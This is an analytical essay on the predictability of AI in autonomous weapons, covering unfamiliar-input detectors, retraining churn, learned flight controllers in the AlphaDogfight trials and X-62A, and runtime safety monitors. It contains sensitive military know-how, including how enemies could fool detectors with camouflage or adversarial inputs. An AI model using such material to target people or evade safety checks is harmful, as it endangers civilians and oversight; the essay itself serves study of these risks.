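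Digital pictures do not meet the second condition, because the number of possible pictures is finite. Fang and colleagues show that, for standard fully connected networks, detecting unfamiliar inputs that do not overlap with familiar ones is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This helps little in practice, because the number is astronomical even for small pictures and the guarantee concerns what happens as the training data grow without limit.

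A more useful approach is to assume a gap between familiar and unfamiliar objects. Suppose familiar vehicles are between 6 and 10 metres long, and no unfamiliar object comes within half a metre of any familiar length. A detector can then accept every length within half a metre of a training example. It will never accept an unfamiliar object, and it will mistakenly flag fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that this works in general. If the familiar data also have a limited spread, developers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Without a gap, it is not enough that familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on standard tests because the test data happen to have helpful properties such as a gap.

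These theorems rule out a detector that works against everything, though one may still work against a particular list of objects. Fang and colleagues therefore recommend different algorithms for different situations. The gap assumption is a poor fit for war, because decoys are meant to look like real targets and camouflage is meant to make real targets look like their surroundings.

### What 135 warnings are worth

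Suppose the munition's camera picks up 1,000 objects during its two-hour flight, and 50 of them are unfamiliar. The detector flags 80 per cent of the unfamiliar objects (40) and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 950 familiar objects (95). Only 40 of its 135 warnings, or about 30 per cent, are right.

The same detector gives quite different results when unfamiliar objects are rarer or more common.

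| Unfamiliar objects in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 89% |

The last row might describe the first day of heavy snow. The warnings are then mostly right, but the detector misses 100 unfamiliar objects, which make up 18 per cent of everything it leaves unflagged. In the middle row, unfamiliar objects make up 1.2 per cent of everything left unflagged, down from 5 per cent without a detector. Some missed objects will do no harm, since the classifier may give them a low score or even classify them correctly.

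An operator who receives 135 warnings in two hours gets one about every 53 seconds. She may fall behind if she examines each carefully, but if she learns that seven in ten are false and starts dismissing them, she'll dismiss some of the 40 real ones too. Cockburn (2025) notes that short decision times make failures more likely, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute at most. Even an operator with more time may not be able to tell from the same blurred picture whether the warning is right.

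There is little direct evidence on how soldiers treat such warnings. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions that in earlier tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help. Operators may also trust the system too much. Spazian and colleagues warn that adding backup safeguards can weaken human oversight through automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. A detector may have this effect if the operator takes the absence of a warning to mean that all is well. A 2016 UNIDIR paper suggested that pairing people with machines would not be enough by itself to prevent unintended harm.

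Cropsey, an Air Force official, is more hopeful. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*) that when an AI system has a narrow use, operators can have "a fairly good intuition" of what its results should look like and can check them. That is plausible for a munition that searches for radars in a desert, but checking requires a connection to an operator. A drone without an antenna, like the Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia, cannot send a warning, so its software has to respond to the detector automatically.

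### Holding fire by default

The weapon could automatically hold fire when a detector warns that conditions are unfamiliar. Nobody would have to read the warnings, and a false one would lead to a missed opportunity rather than a death. This is the strongest argument for using these detectors despite their errors.

The earlier search calculation can be used to estimate the benefit. Its assumptions were that a munition would encounter, on average, 0.2 matching civilian objects and 0.8 enemy radars, and would dive on the first match. Now suppose that the civilian objects are unfamiliar, the enemy radars are familiar, and the munition skips anything the detector flags and keeps searching.

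| Detector | Civilian objects flagged | Enemy radars flagged | Chance of striking a civilian object | Chance of striking an enemy radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 13% | 51% |
| Ordinary threshold | 80% | 10% | 3% | 50% |
| Cautious threshold | 96% | 30% | 0.6% | 43% |
| Ordinary threshold, civilian objects close to the target class | 20% | 10% | 11% | 48% |

With the ordinary threshold, the risk to civilians falls by more than three-quarters with almost no loss of military effectiveness, because a munition that holds fire on a civilian lorry can still find an enemy radar later. The cautious threshold reduces the risk much further, but the munition then strikes an enemy radar in 43 searches out of 100 instead of 51, a reduction many commanders would accept. The last row shows that holding fire by default achieves little if the civilian objects resemble the target so closely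 that the detector misses them four times in five.

The calculation also assumes that the detector checks each object only once. A munition that circles for two hours may film the same lorry from many angles. If the detector had an independent 20 per cent chance of missing the lorry on each pass, it would have a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^5) of missing it at least once in five passes. Designers could reduce this problem by making the munition store the position of everything it has flagged and never dive there, but this would work only if the lorry didn't move.

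An enemy who learns of the default can exploit it by making vehicles look strange. Welding a metal shed onto a radar lorry might protect it better than armour. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Commanders under pressure may respond to such losses by lowering the threshold, which brings back the risk to civilians. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) discuss attackers who craft inputs to cause errors in autonomous weapons in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*. Attackers could use the same techniques to make a protected object look familiar, so that the detector does not flag it.

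Holding fire is not always the safe choice, just as a self-driving car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a crash behind it. A loitering munition that does not dive usually harms nobody on the ground, but if a ship's defence gun holds fire because an incoming missile is of a new type, the ship may be lost. For weapons like this gun, a default of not firing avoids some deaths at the risk of others, and the right threshold for firing depends on what else is in the sky.

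### A written rule meets something new

Cummings writes that the vast majority of AI now in weapons still follows written rules. These weapons also meet unfamiliar objects, usually without signalling any uncertainty. The radar-rule munition ignores a new enemy radar at 3.3 gigahertz, but it dives on a civilian weather radar that transmits at 3.0 gigahertz with the right pulse timing. A descending Tornado likewise met the Patriot's criteria.

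The radar rule provides some crude protection against unfamiliar signals because it sets upper and lower limits on both frequency and pulse timing. The weapon does not dive at anything outside those limits. The simple length-and-height classifier had no upper limit, which is why the block of flats scored so highly. A written rule can have the same defect. An anti-vehicle mine has no upper limit on weight, so it also responds to a school bus that its designers never considered.

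Replacing the image classifier with an equally accurate rule would therefore let an engineer find out beforehand which new objects the munition might strike, although it would still meet new objects and strike some of them. She can look up what else transmits between 2.9 and 3.1 gigahertz in the search area, and if a new civilian radar goes on sale next year, she can check its data sheet against the card. No register lists the objects that a network will score above 0.95. She would have to obtain pictures of each new object, in snow and in fog, and run them through the network, and she could do that only for objects she had thought of.

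## Differences between training runs and software versions

An engineer who tests the image classifier on pictures of civilian radars and snow-covered lorries learns how one set of weights responds to them. If the developers retrain the network with the same code and photographs, they will usually get different weights. The new network may be just as accurate on average but respond differently to some of those pictures.

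### Why the same code and data give a different network

The training program chooses the starting weights at random, shuffles the pictures and shows them to the network in small groups. It may also crop pictures at random or temporarily switch off random parts of the network, a technique called dropout. The program derives all these random choices from a starting number called the random seed. A different seed gives the network different starting weights and a different order of pictures.

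Hardware can have a similar effect. The rounding differences that rarely matter in a finished network can grow during training, because every later adjustment depends on the earlier ones. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied partly trained networks, slightly changed one copy, and trained both copies on identical data with no other randomness. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the copies diverge. Networks with weights halfway between the two copies had a higher error than either, which showed that the copies had settled on distinct solutions. The same change later in training had much less effect. Networks already trained on another task were also far more stable, although their stability varied greatly between tasks.

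Researchers disagree about which source of randomness matters most. Some studies reviewed in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) identify the starting weights as the main source, while one identifies the order of the data. Another found that changing one bit of the starting weights produced as much disagreement between networks as changing every source of randomness. Controlling only one source may therefore reduce the variation very little.

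Developers can try to control every source of randomness in training. In *GzDRL* (2026), which used a simulated hovering task, the learning curves from five training runs with the same seed coincided, while those from five runs with different seeds varied widely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the settings for exact repetition can slow training and may not make every operation on a graphics processor repeatable. Even when these settings work, they only reproduce the old network. Developers who update a weapon want to change its data or code, and reusing the seed does not guarantee that the result will resemble the previous version.

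### How much two equally accurate classifiers can disagree

Suppose two classifiers sort the same 1,000 pictures into "target" and "non-target", and each gets 950 right. If both get the same 50 wrong, they never disagree, but if they have no errors in common, they disagree on 100 pictures, or 10 per cent.

If their errors are independent, the chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75 per cent. The reverse is equally likely, so they disagree on 9.5 per cent of pictures. Both are wrong on only 0.25 per cent, and in those cases they agree, because there are only two possible answers. In general,

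disagreement = first error rate + second error rate − 2 × share of cases where both are wrong.

Predictive churn is the share of cases on which two versions of a model give different answers. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers, one right 90 per cent of the time and the other 91 per cent. Their churn can be anywhere from 1 to 19 per cent, so published accuracy figures are a poor guide to how similarly two weapons will behave.

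### What researchers have found since 2017

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues used it to train a simulated running figure ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's results. The averages differed so much that, by a standard statistical test, a gap this large had a probability of 0.0016 of arising by chance. Someone who saw only the two averaged curves might have concluded that they came from different training methods.

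*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar problem in image recognition. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their seeds. All scored about 75.9 per cent on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, their average accuracy was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's score on the standard test poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated pictures.

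Pairs of these networks disagreed on 16 per cent of the standard test pictures. If their errors were independent, they would have disagreed on at least 37 per cent, so the networks shared many of their mistakes. On ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on 51 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent on standard pictures of the same kinds of object. Pairs of larger networks with more pre-training disagreed less, but still on 25 per cent of ObjectNet. Networks that only separate targets from non-targets would probably disagree less, because the networks tested had many labels to choose from and could be wrong in different ways.

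D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera used in training but differed markedly on a fifth. Similarly, two networks that perform alike with a munition's current camera may perform differently with a new one.

Jordan's results are more reassuring about average performance. He ran the same training 60,000 times, and the best and worst networks differed by 1.4 points on the test. However, the networks in the top quarter on one half of the test pictures were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so most of the difference came from which pictures happened to be in the test. Retraining would therefore hardly change the total number of mistakes on a battlefield that resembles the training data, though it could change which objects the network gets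 wrong. One test picture, for example, was classified correctly by only 36 per cent of the networks. The reassuring result did not hold when the test data differed from the training data.

Recent work on speech recognition shows how large the difference can then be. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted the same pre-trained model six times with different seeds. The word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on familiar audiobook recordings but differed by up to 8.57 points on recordings from the public. The version that did best on the audiobooks did worst on the public recordings. Training on more varied speech, and about twice as much of it, reduced the effects of the seed but did not eliminate them.

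Mathematical guarantees can vary even more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the share of pictures for which a verifier could prove that small changes would not alter the classification. Across ten seeds, the highest and lowest shares were 83 percentage points apart. A proof about one network remains valid for that network, but it gives little reason to expect the same guarantee after retraining.

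### How a better average can hide new mistakes

An update can correct many mistakes and introduce others. If the old version of the image classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test pictures right and the new version gets 960 right, the new version may still misclassify some pictures that the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 925 | 25 |
| Old version wrong | 35 | 15 |

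Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but 60 of the 1,000 answers change, so the churn is 6 per cent. In 25 cases, the old version was right and the new one is wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these negative flips and divide their number by the total number of cases, which gives 2.5 per cent here. Other researchers divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 2.6 per cent.

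These flips matter to an operator who has learned what the old version does well. If it reliably ignored tractors, she may have stopped checking the search area for them. If many of the 25 new mistakes involve tractors, the munition has become more dangerous to farmers even though its average accuracy has improved.

Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, with a much more accurate one. In about 3 per cent of cases, the new network was still wrong where AlexNet had been right. They reduced these negative flips by penalising the new network during training for departing from the old one's outputs, especially where the old one had been right. When they retrained the same type of network, this cut negative flips from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent, while the error rate rose only from 30.3 to 30.5 per cent. Averaging several networks worked better, but required about 15 times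 as many weights, which may be too many for the computer in a small munition.

Wartime updates often have to add a new type of vehicle. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) identifies adding categories as the change most likely to cause negative flips, and notes that these flips can affect even confident classifications. An update can also make a classifier less resistant to deliberately altered pictures, which measuring accuracy on unaltered pictures would not reveal. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) examines this problem.

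Engineers would like to know in advance which cases an update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for ways to predict these failures in small language models. Each update raised average accuracy across the tasks by at least 4 points, yet on one set of programming problems the new versions failed at least 8 per cent of those the old ones had solved. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions but often not for harder mathematics or programming. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) had more success by training one extra model and checking where the two models disagreed. On every chemistry dataset tested, disagreement was better than a single model's uncertainty at identifying which predictions would change. A munition could carry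 two networks and hold fire when they disagree, although this would not catch mistakes that both make.

### What testing evidence survives an update

In Ukraine, both sides have repeatedly changed drone software within weeks or months as the other side found countermeasures. Six of seven manufacturers passed tests for Brave1 in 2026, but the results apply to the software their drones carried that day. Civilian companies may update even faster. The engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) retrained models at intervals ranging from an hour to a few months.

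Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, warn that retraining can make a military system that was ready at deployment "un-ready" later. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, this could happen when repeated tuning for one theatre worsens performance in other environments, including some in the original training data. For example, an army that spent a winter tuning an image classifier on images of snowy fields could not assume that it still worked over a desert.

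If an update changes only the network, earlier tests of the warhead and airframe remain valid. The old version's results on stored pictures do not carry over, but the test team can easily run the same pictures through the new version. Test flights are harder to reuse. If the new version would dive twelve minutes into a recorded flight, when the old version kept circling, the recording does not contain the pictures the camera would have taken during the dive.

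A simple calculation gives a limit on how much accuracy an update can have lost. Each additional mistake requires a changed answer, so

new accuracy ≥ old accuracy − churn.

If the old version was right on 98 per cent of a set of recorded pictures and the new version changes 1 per cent of the answers, the new version must be right on at least 97 per cent. The team can measure churn by comparing the two versions' answers, without labelling more pictures. It can therefore use far more footage than it could label, but the limit holds only if the old accuracy figure applies to that footage too. The limit does not cover conditions missing from the footage, where D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that churn may be much higher.

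The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers the design, testing and fielding of autonomous weapons. It also requires regression testing after later changes, which means rerunning earlier tests to check that the changes have not broken anything.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and the ICRC's guidance extends this to weapons modified after an earlier review. Correcting the battery display should not require a new legal review, but adding lorries to the target profile clearly should. Retraining is a harder case because it can change which objects trigger a strike without changing the written target profile.

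Reviewing every retrained network from scratch would be slow, so armies might skip reviews. It would be better for reviewers to set limits in advance. For example, an update could go ahead without a new review if churn stayed below 1 per cent, the new version made no new mistakes on a set of pictures of ambulances and tractors, and the permitted areas of use did not change. The US Food and Drug Administration already approves plans for some software changes to medical devices in advance. Limits for weapons would need revising more often than those for medical devices, because enemies would try to exploit weapon updates.

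### Updates to hand-written code

Programmers also break things that used to work, which is why regression testing existed long before machine learning became common. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The system counted time in tenths of a second, but its computer stored 0.1 slightly inaccurately. After the system had been running continuously for 100 hours, the error had grown to about a third of a second.

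The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that an update had contributed to the failure. Programmers had added a more accurate time conversion in only some of the places that needed it. Before the update, the system subtracted one inaccurate time from another, and most of the error cancelled out. Afterward, it sometimes subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the error no longer cancelled and the results were worse than before.

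Skeel could still trace the failure to particular calculations. If a programmer raises the upper frequency limit on the radar-rule card from 3.1 to 3.3 gigahertz, an engineer can compare the two cards and see that only signals in the added band can trigger new dives. In a large program the effects of a change are harder to trace, but engineers can still see which lines have changed and concentrate their tests on the functions that use them. Retraining the classifier may change all of its tens of millions of weights, and engineers could not work out from a list of those changes which objects to test.

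Replacing the classifier with an equally accurate written rule would also remove the variation between training runs. Two programmers might write different rules from the same instructions, but every copy of a finished rule is the same.

### How far fixing the version solves the problem

A developer can copy a finished network just as exactly. The army can choose one network, install it on every munition and refuse further updates. It can check which version a munition carries by calculating a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if even one bit of the file changes. It can also rerun the old tests before accepting a replacement, and return to the old version if the new one does badly.

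Variation between training runs need not cause surprises in combat. Random seeds affect which network the developers produce, but they have no further effect once that network is frozen. An army has more control over which version it deploys than over outside conditions such as road traffic. Variation between versions is therefore mainly a management problem, and an army is at fault if it loses track of its versions.

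Fixing the version has a drawback in war, however, because the old network may consistently attack a new decoy that the enemy introduces. Keeping old versions as a fallback helps only if they still work under current conditions. Armies may also have several versions in service at once, so a commander would need to know which one is on the launcher and which tests apply to it. New versions may arrive faster as AI writes more of the code. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that American guidance on such work took effect on 8 September 2026.

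Fixing the software version also does not make the network's responses to new objects foreseeable. The munition may pass every regression test and still dive on a combine harvester if the test pictures contain none. With version control, every munition will make the same mistake, which at least allows investigators to reproduce it and warn other units.

A weapon that keeps learning after fielding loses even this advantage. The version that passed the tests no longer exists, and two weapons that were identical when they left the factory may soon respond differently to the same vehicle. A loitering munition has little chance to learn from its own strikes because the first one destroys it, but a ship's defence gun or a reusable drone could keep learning for years. Its crew could periodically freeze the weights and test them before the next mission, as they would any other update.

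## Learned controllers with known goals and unforeseen methods

The image classifier only determines what counts as a target. A neural network can also fly the weapon, turning sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces many times a second. The developers may have good reason to expect the weapon to reach its target but be unable to predict how it will get there.

### Learning to fly by trial and reward

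Developers often train such a controller by reinforcement learning, which relies on trial and error instead of labelled examples. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, trained to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in close combat. At each moment the controller receives a state, which includes the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft. It chooses an action, which is a setting of the throttle and control surfaces, 50 times a second. The reward is a number that scores the result, and the policy is the learned mapping from states to actions. The actions are close to random at first, but training adjusts the policy's weights so that actions leading to a higher total reward become more likely.

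Because the total score matters, a policy can learn to accept a loss now for a gain later. If turning away loses 1 point but sets up a shot worth 5 points ten seconds later, the turn gains 4 points overall, and training will favour it over flying straight on, which gains nothing.

The simulator rewarded only damage to the opponent, which an aircraft flying at random almost never inflicts. Lockheed's engineers therefore used reward shaping, which meant adding smaller rewards for things like pointing the nose closer to the opponent. They trained three basic policies, each for up to a month, and another that switched between them ten times a second.

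DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* how their laboratory trained a similar controller by self-play. The newest version fought frozen copies of earlier versions. Once it won often enough, a frozen copy of it joined these opponents, and training continued. No pilot demonstrated any manoeuvres, so the developers had no list of the ones the controller would use.

### Sure of the result, unsure of the next move

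Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this combination Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about a mind much greater than his own. The online Arbital encyclopedia entry *Vingean uncertainty* explains the idea using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not always predict its moves. But they knew that it chose moves for how much they would help it win, so they could be more confident about the game's result than about any particular move.

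Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that this applies to prediction without a machine's help. A programmer with a second copy of Deep Blue could run it on the same position and read off the move.

Holland Michel's example of operational predictability is a drone sent into a cave. People outside do not know where the drone will turn because they do not know where the passages are. This uncertainty is situational, since a map of the cave would be enough to trace the path of a drone that always takes the left-hand passage. Deep Blue's move is a case of system unpredictability, because a chess player can see the whole board and still not know what Deep Blue will do.

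Arbital contrasts Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary program that picks each move at random, with the probability that a human observer would give to Deep Blue playing it. The observer is as unsure of Deep Blue's next move as of RandomBlue's, but expects Deep Blue to do much better. An odd move is probably a blunder if it comes from RandomBlue, but a good move that the observer missed if it comes from Deep Blue.

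An operator who watches a drone make a strange turn has to decide which of these programs it resembles. Suppose the controller is faulty on 1 mission in 100, and that it makes a strange turn on half of the faulty missions and 5 per cent of the sound ones. In 10,000 missions, 50 faulty ones and 495 sound ones will include a strange turn, so only about 9 per cent of the missions with strange turns involve a fault. If the operator aborts after every strange turn, she will mostly abandon sound missions, but if she never aborts, she will let all the faulty ones continue.

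Running a copy is less useful for predicting what a flight controller will do than for predicting a classifier's output. Pope and colleagues gave identical networks identical inputs on different types of graphics processor, and the outputs differed by about 0.000001. Such a difference would rarely change a classification, but each of a controller's actions affects its next input. The controller took 50 actions a second, and the simulated aircraft drifted onto different paths, which turned some wins into losses. The engineers dealt with this by dropping the later decimal places. Even with a perfect copy, no one could predict a real fight without knowing what the opponent would do.

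### Head-on gun attacks in the AlphaDogfight trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, organised the AlphaDogfight trials to test whether software could learn close air combat. Eight teams entered controllers. In the three-day final in August 2020, the controllers fought agents built by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, then each other, and the best four went into a knockout round. Heron Systems, a small company, won that round by beating Lockheed Martin 16–4. Heron's controller, Falco, then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 instructor with the call sign Banger. Lockheed's controller also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course 5–0.

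The simulated guns fired no shells. An aircraft inflicted damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500,

which rises from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other and the gap closes by 1,250 feet a second, or about 740 knots. They pass through the whole range in two seconds, at an average of 0.5 damage a second, so an aircraft that aims perfectly does 1 unit of damage. If full health is 1, that is enough to win in a single pass.

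Falco fought in much this way. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an American news organisation, it turned towards its opponent at the start of each fight, flew directly at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. A US Navy squadron commander explains in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* that training rules ban forward gun attacks because of the collision risk, so most pilots are not in the habit of making them. A person would have about three seconds to aim and would probably miss. In the five fights, Falco made 15 valid gun attacks and Banger made none.

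Nobody programmed the head-on attack, but an engineer could have seen from the scoring that it would be rewarded. Two of Lockheed's three basic policies earned rewards for pointing at the opponent from any direction, which is why, Pope and colleagues explain, both learned to attack "from all sides, including head on". The engineers penalized flying too close only in the third policy, and only when it was chasing an opponent from behind.

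It was harder to foresee how well a controller would aim. In *DARPA*, Aviation Week's report on the final, Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, says that both aircraft did damage when Heron's controller, Falco, flew nose to nose with Lockheed's. But Lockheed's lost its aim for fractions of a second, and Falco gained the advantage. Bell credits Falco's smoother control. Falco adjusted its flight about 10 times a second, while many competitors apparently did so 50 times.

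The tactic achieved what the contest rewarded, so it differs from a failure in which the reward does not match the intended goal. Its value would be more doubtful in a real fight, because an aircraft that destroys another at such close range may fly into the debris. The simulator also gave Falco perfect information about its opponent, and Banger, who sat in a chair wearing a virtual-reality headset, felt none of the forces that tire a pilot in tight turns.

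By the end, a spectator had good reason to be more confident that Falco would win than about how it would turn next. It had scored 213 kills against other controllers and lost 16 times. Its software had not changed between those fights, because the rules did not let controllers learn during the contest. Banger could learn, and in the last fight he descended towards the minimum altitude, below which an aircraft lost automatically. Heron's agents had broken this limit in almost half of defensive situations in earlier trials, but this time Falco stayed above it and won.

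### Learned controllers in real aircraft

The US Air Force now flies AI controllers on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. In *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*, Kohler describes its earlier mock combat under a DARPA programme as the first dogfight between a human and AI. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pointed out that such flights were still far from war because the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries.

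The tests have since become more demanding. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes training a controller in billions of simulated missions to evade missiles. Students at the Air Force's test pilot school then flew it on the X-62A in more than 100 test points. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to direct the aircraft towards a real target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights.

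The intercepts are evidence that the controller can reach its target under test conditions, but another pilot could not use them to predict which way the aircraft will turn on the way there. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the X-62A flies with test pilots who can disengage the AI agent, a safeguard that a munition does not have.

During the missile-evasion tests, the students also tried software that monitors how closely a controller's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. This could help the operator who sees a strange turn, because a turn that the controller also makes in simulation is less likely to be a fault. She could not use the software to judge whether the turn is safe for people nearby.

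### When an unforeseen method matters

An operator can ignore a controller's method if she knows its goal, the controller will very probably achieve that goal, and every method it is permitted to use is lawful and safe. Chess meets the last condition because no legal move hurts anybody.

A drone that is free to choose its route may meet it too. Suppose the imaginary loitering munition has a learned controller that picks a path across 40 kilometres of empty desert to its search area, with no other aircraft nearby. The operator may not know which of a thousand paths it will take, but nobody is worse off under any of them. The unpredictability may even help, because the enemy doesn't know the path either. *Responsible AI Symposium*, from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, argues that a swarm is harder to defend against and may achieve its objective more reliably if its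 individual drones behave unpredictably.

Suppose a friendly Patriot battery stands beside the route. If the learned route included a descent like the Tornado's in 2003, the battery might mistake the drone for a missile and fire. Near a border, a drone that heads straight for a neighbouring country's radar before turning away may look like the start of an attack. The controller has the same goal and chance of success as in the empty desert, but some of the permitted paths are no longer safe.

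Human pilots also choose their own manoeuvres, and commanders accept this, but pilots who have trained under the same rules can anticipate one another better. Banger thought the habits from this training had put him at a disadvantage, since he was uncomfortable flying where he might hit something and the controller could exploit that. He also imagined a future AI wingman that could predict his actions with 98 to 99 per cent probability. To stay clear of it, he would need to predict its actions too.

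The method matters more if the munition can choose its angle of attack over a town. Suppose it hits a radar vehicle 95 per cent of the time from any angle, and when it misses, it passes 5 metres above the aiming point and lands 5 / tan(dive angle) metres beyond it. That is about 14 metres for a shallow dive of 20 degrees and less than 2 metres for a steep dive of 70 degrees. If people are waiting at a bus stop 14 metres east of the vehicle, a miss in a shallow dive from the west hits them, while one from the east lands in an empty yard. Training the controller only to hit the vehicle does not favour either approach, because both hit it equally often.

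The operator does not need to predict the angle if she can accept the worst one permitted. If she knew where the vehicle was, she could forbid dives from the west. But when an autonomous weapon selects its own target, she may not know where the vehicle will be or who will be near it. She could instead require dives of at least 60 degrees, which would keep this overshoot below 3 metres in every direction. This rule would not protect people from warhead fragments, and it would make the munition start its dive from higher up, where cloud may hide the target.

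### Hard limits on actions

Designers can enforce a rule like the 60-degree minimum outside the learned controller. They specify which actions are forbidden, and conventional software checks every command before it reaches the control surfaces. The software blocks any command that would break the rule or substitutes the closest permitted one. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives a comparison from chess, in which a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board but knows that it will not knock over the board.

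Hard limits cover only dangers that somebody thought to list and that the weapon can measure. A minimum distance of 500 feet from other aircraft is easy to specify, although the sensors still have to find the aircraft. Nobody can write a similar rule against manoeuvres that a foreign commander might misread.

A limit can also take effect too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not yet hit the wall, but no available action will prevent the crash.

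### A verified backup that takes over

A backup controller solves this problem by taking over while it can still keep the aircraft safe. In the Simplex architecture, the learned controller normally flies the aircraft, and a monitor repeatedly calculates whether a simpler, verified controller could still keep it safe. The monitor switches to this backup when the safety margin is about to run out.

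Suppose a drone must stay above 300 metres, and its backup is a pull-up that reduces the rate of descent by 20 metres a second every second. From a rate of descent of v metres a second, the drone loses v² / 40 metres before it levels out. The backup must therefore take over at a height of at least

300 + v² / 40 metres.

That is 362.5 metres at 50 metres a second and 550 metres at 100 metres a second. The monitor needs no information about why the learned controller is diving or what it will do next.

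A system of this kind saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out in a tight turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof of safety does not depend on what is flying the aircraft. Developers can therefore retrain a learned controller without repeating the proof, which makes frequent updates much easier.

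Switching abruptly to a backup controller can spoil a manoeuvre that was nearly safe. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that gradually blends the original command with the backup's as the aircraft approaches a limit. They tested it on the X-62A in 14 scenarios over five flights. The pilot sometimes tried to break the limits on altitude, area and g-force, and the system enforced them every time. No AI was flying the aircraft, so the tests are only indirect evidence about learned controllers, which might issue combinations of commands that a human would not think to try.

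Verifying the backup controller in advance can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that step with checks during operation. In its case study of F-16s flying in groups, the checks provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

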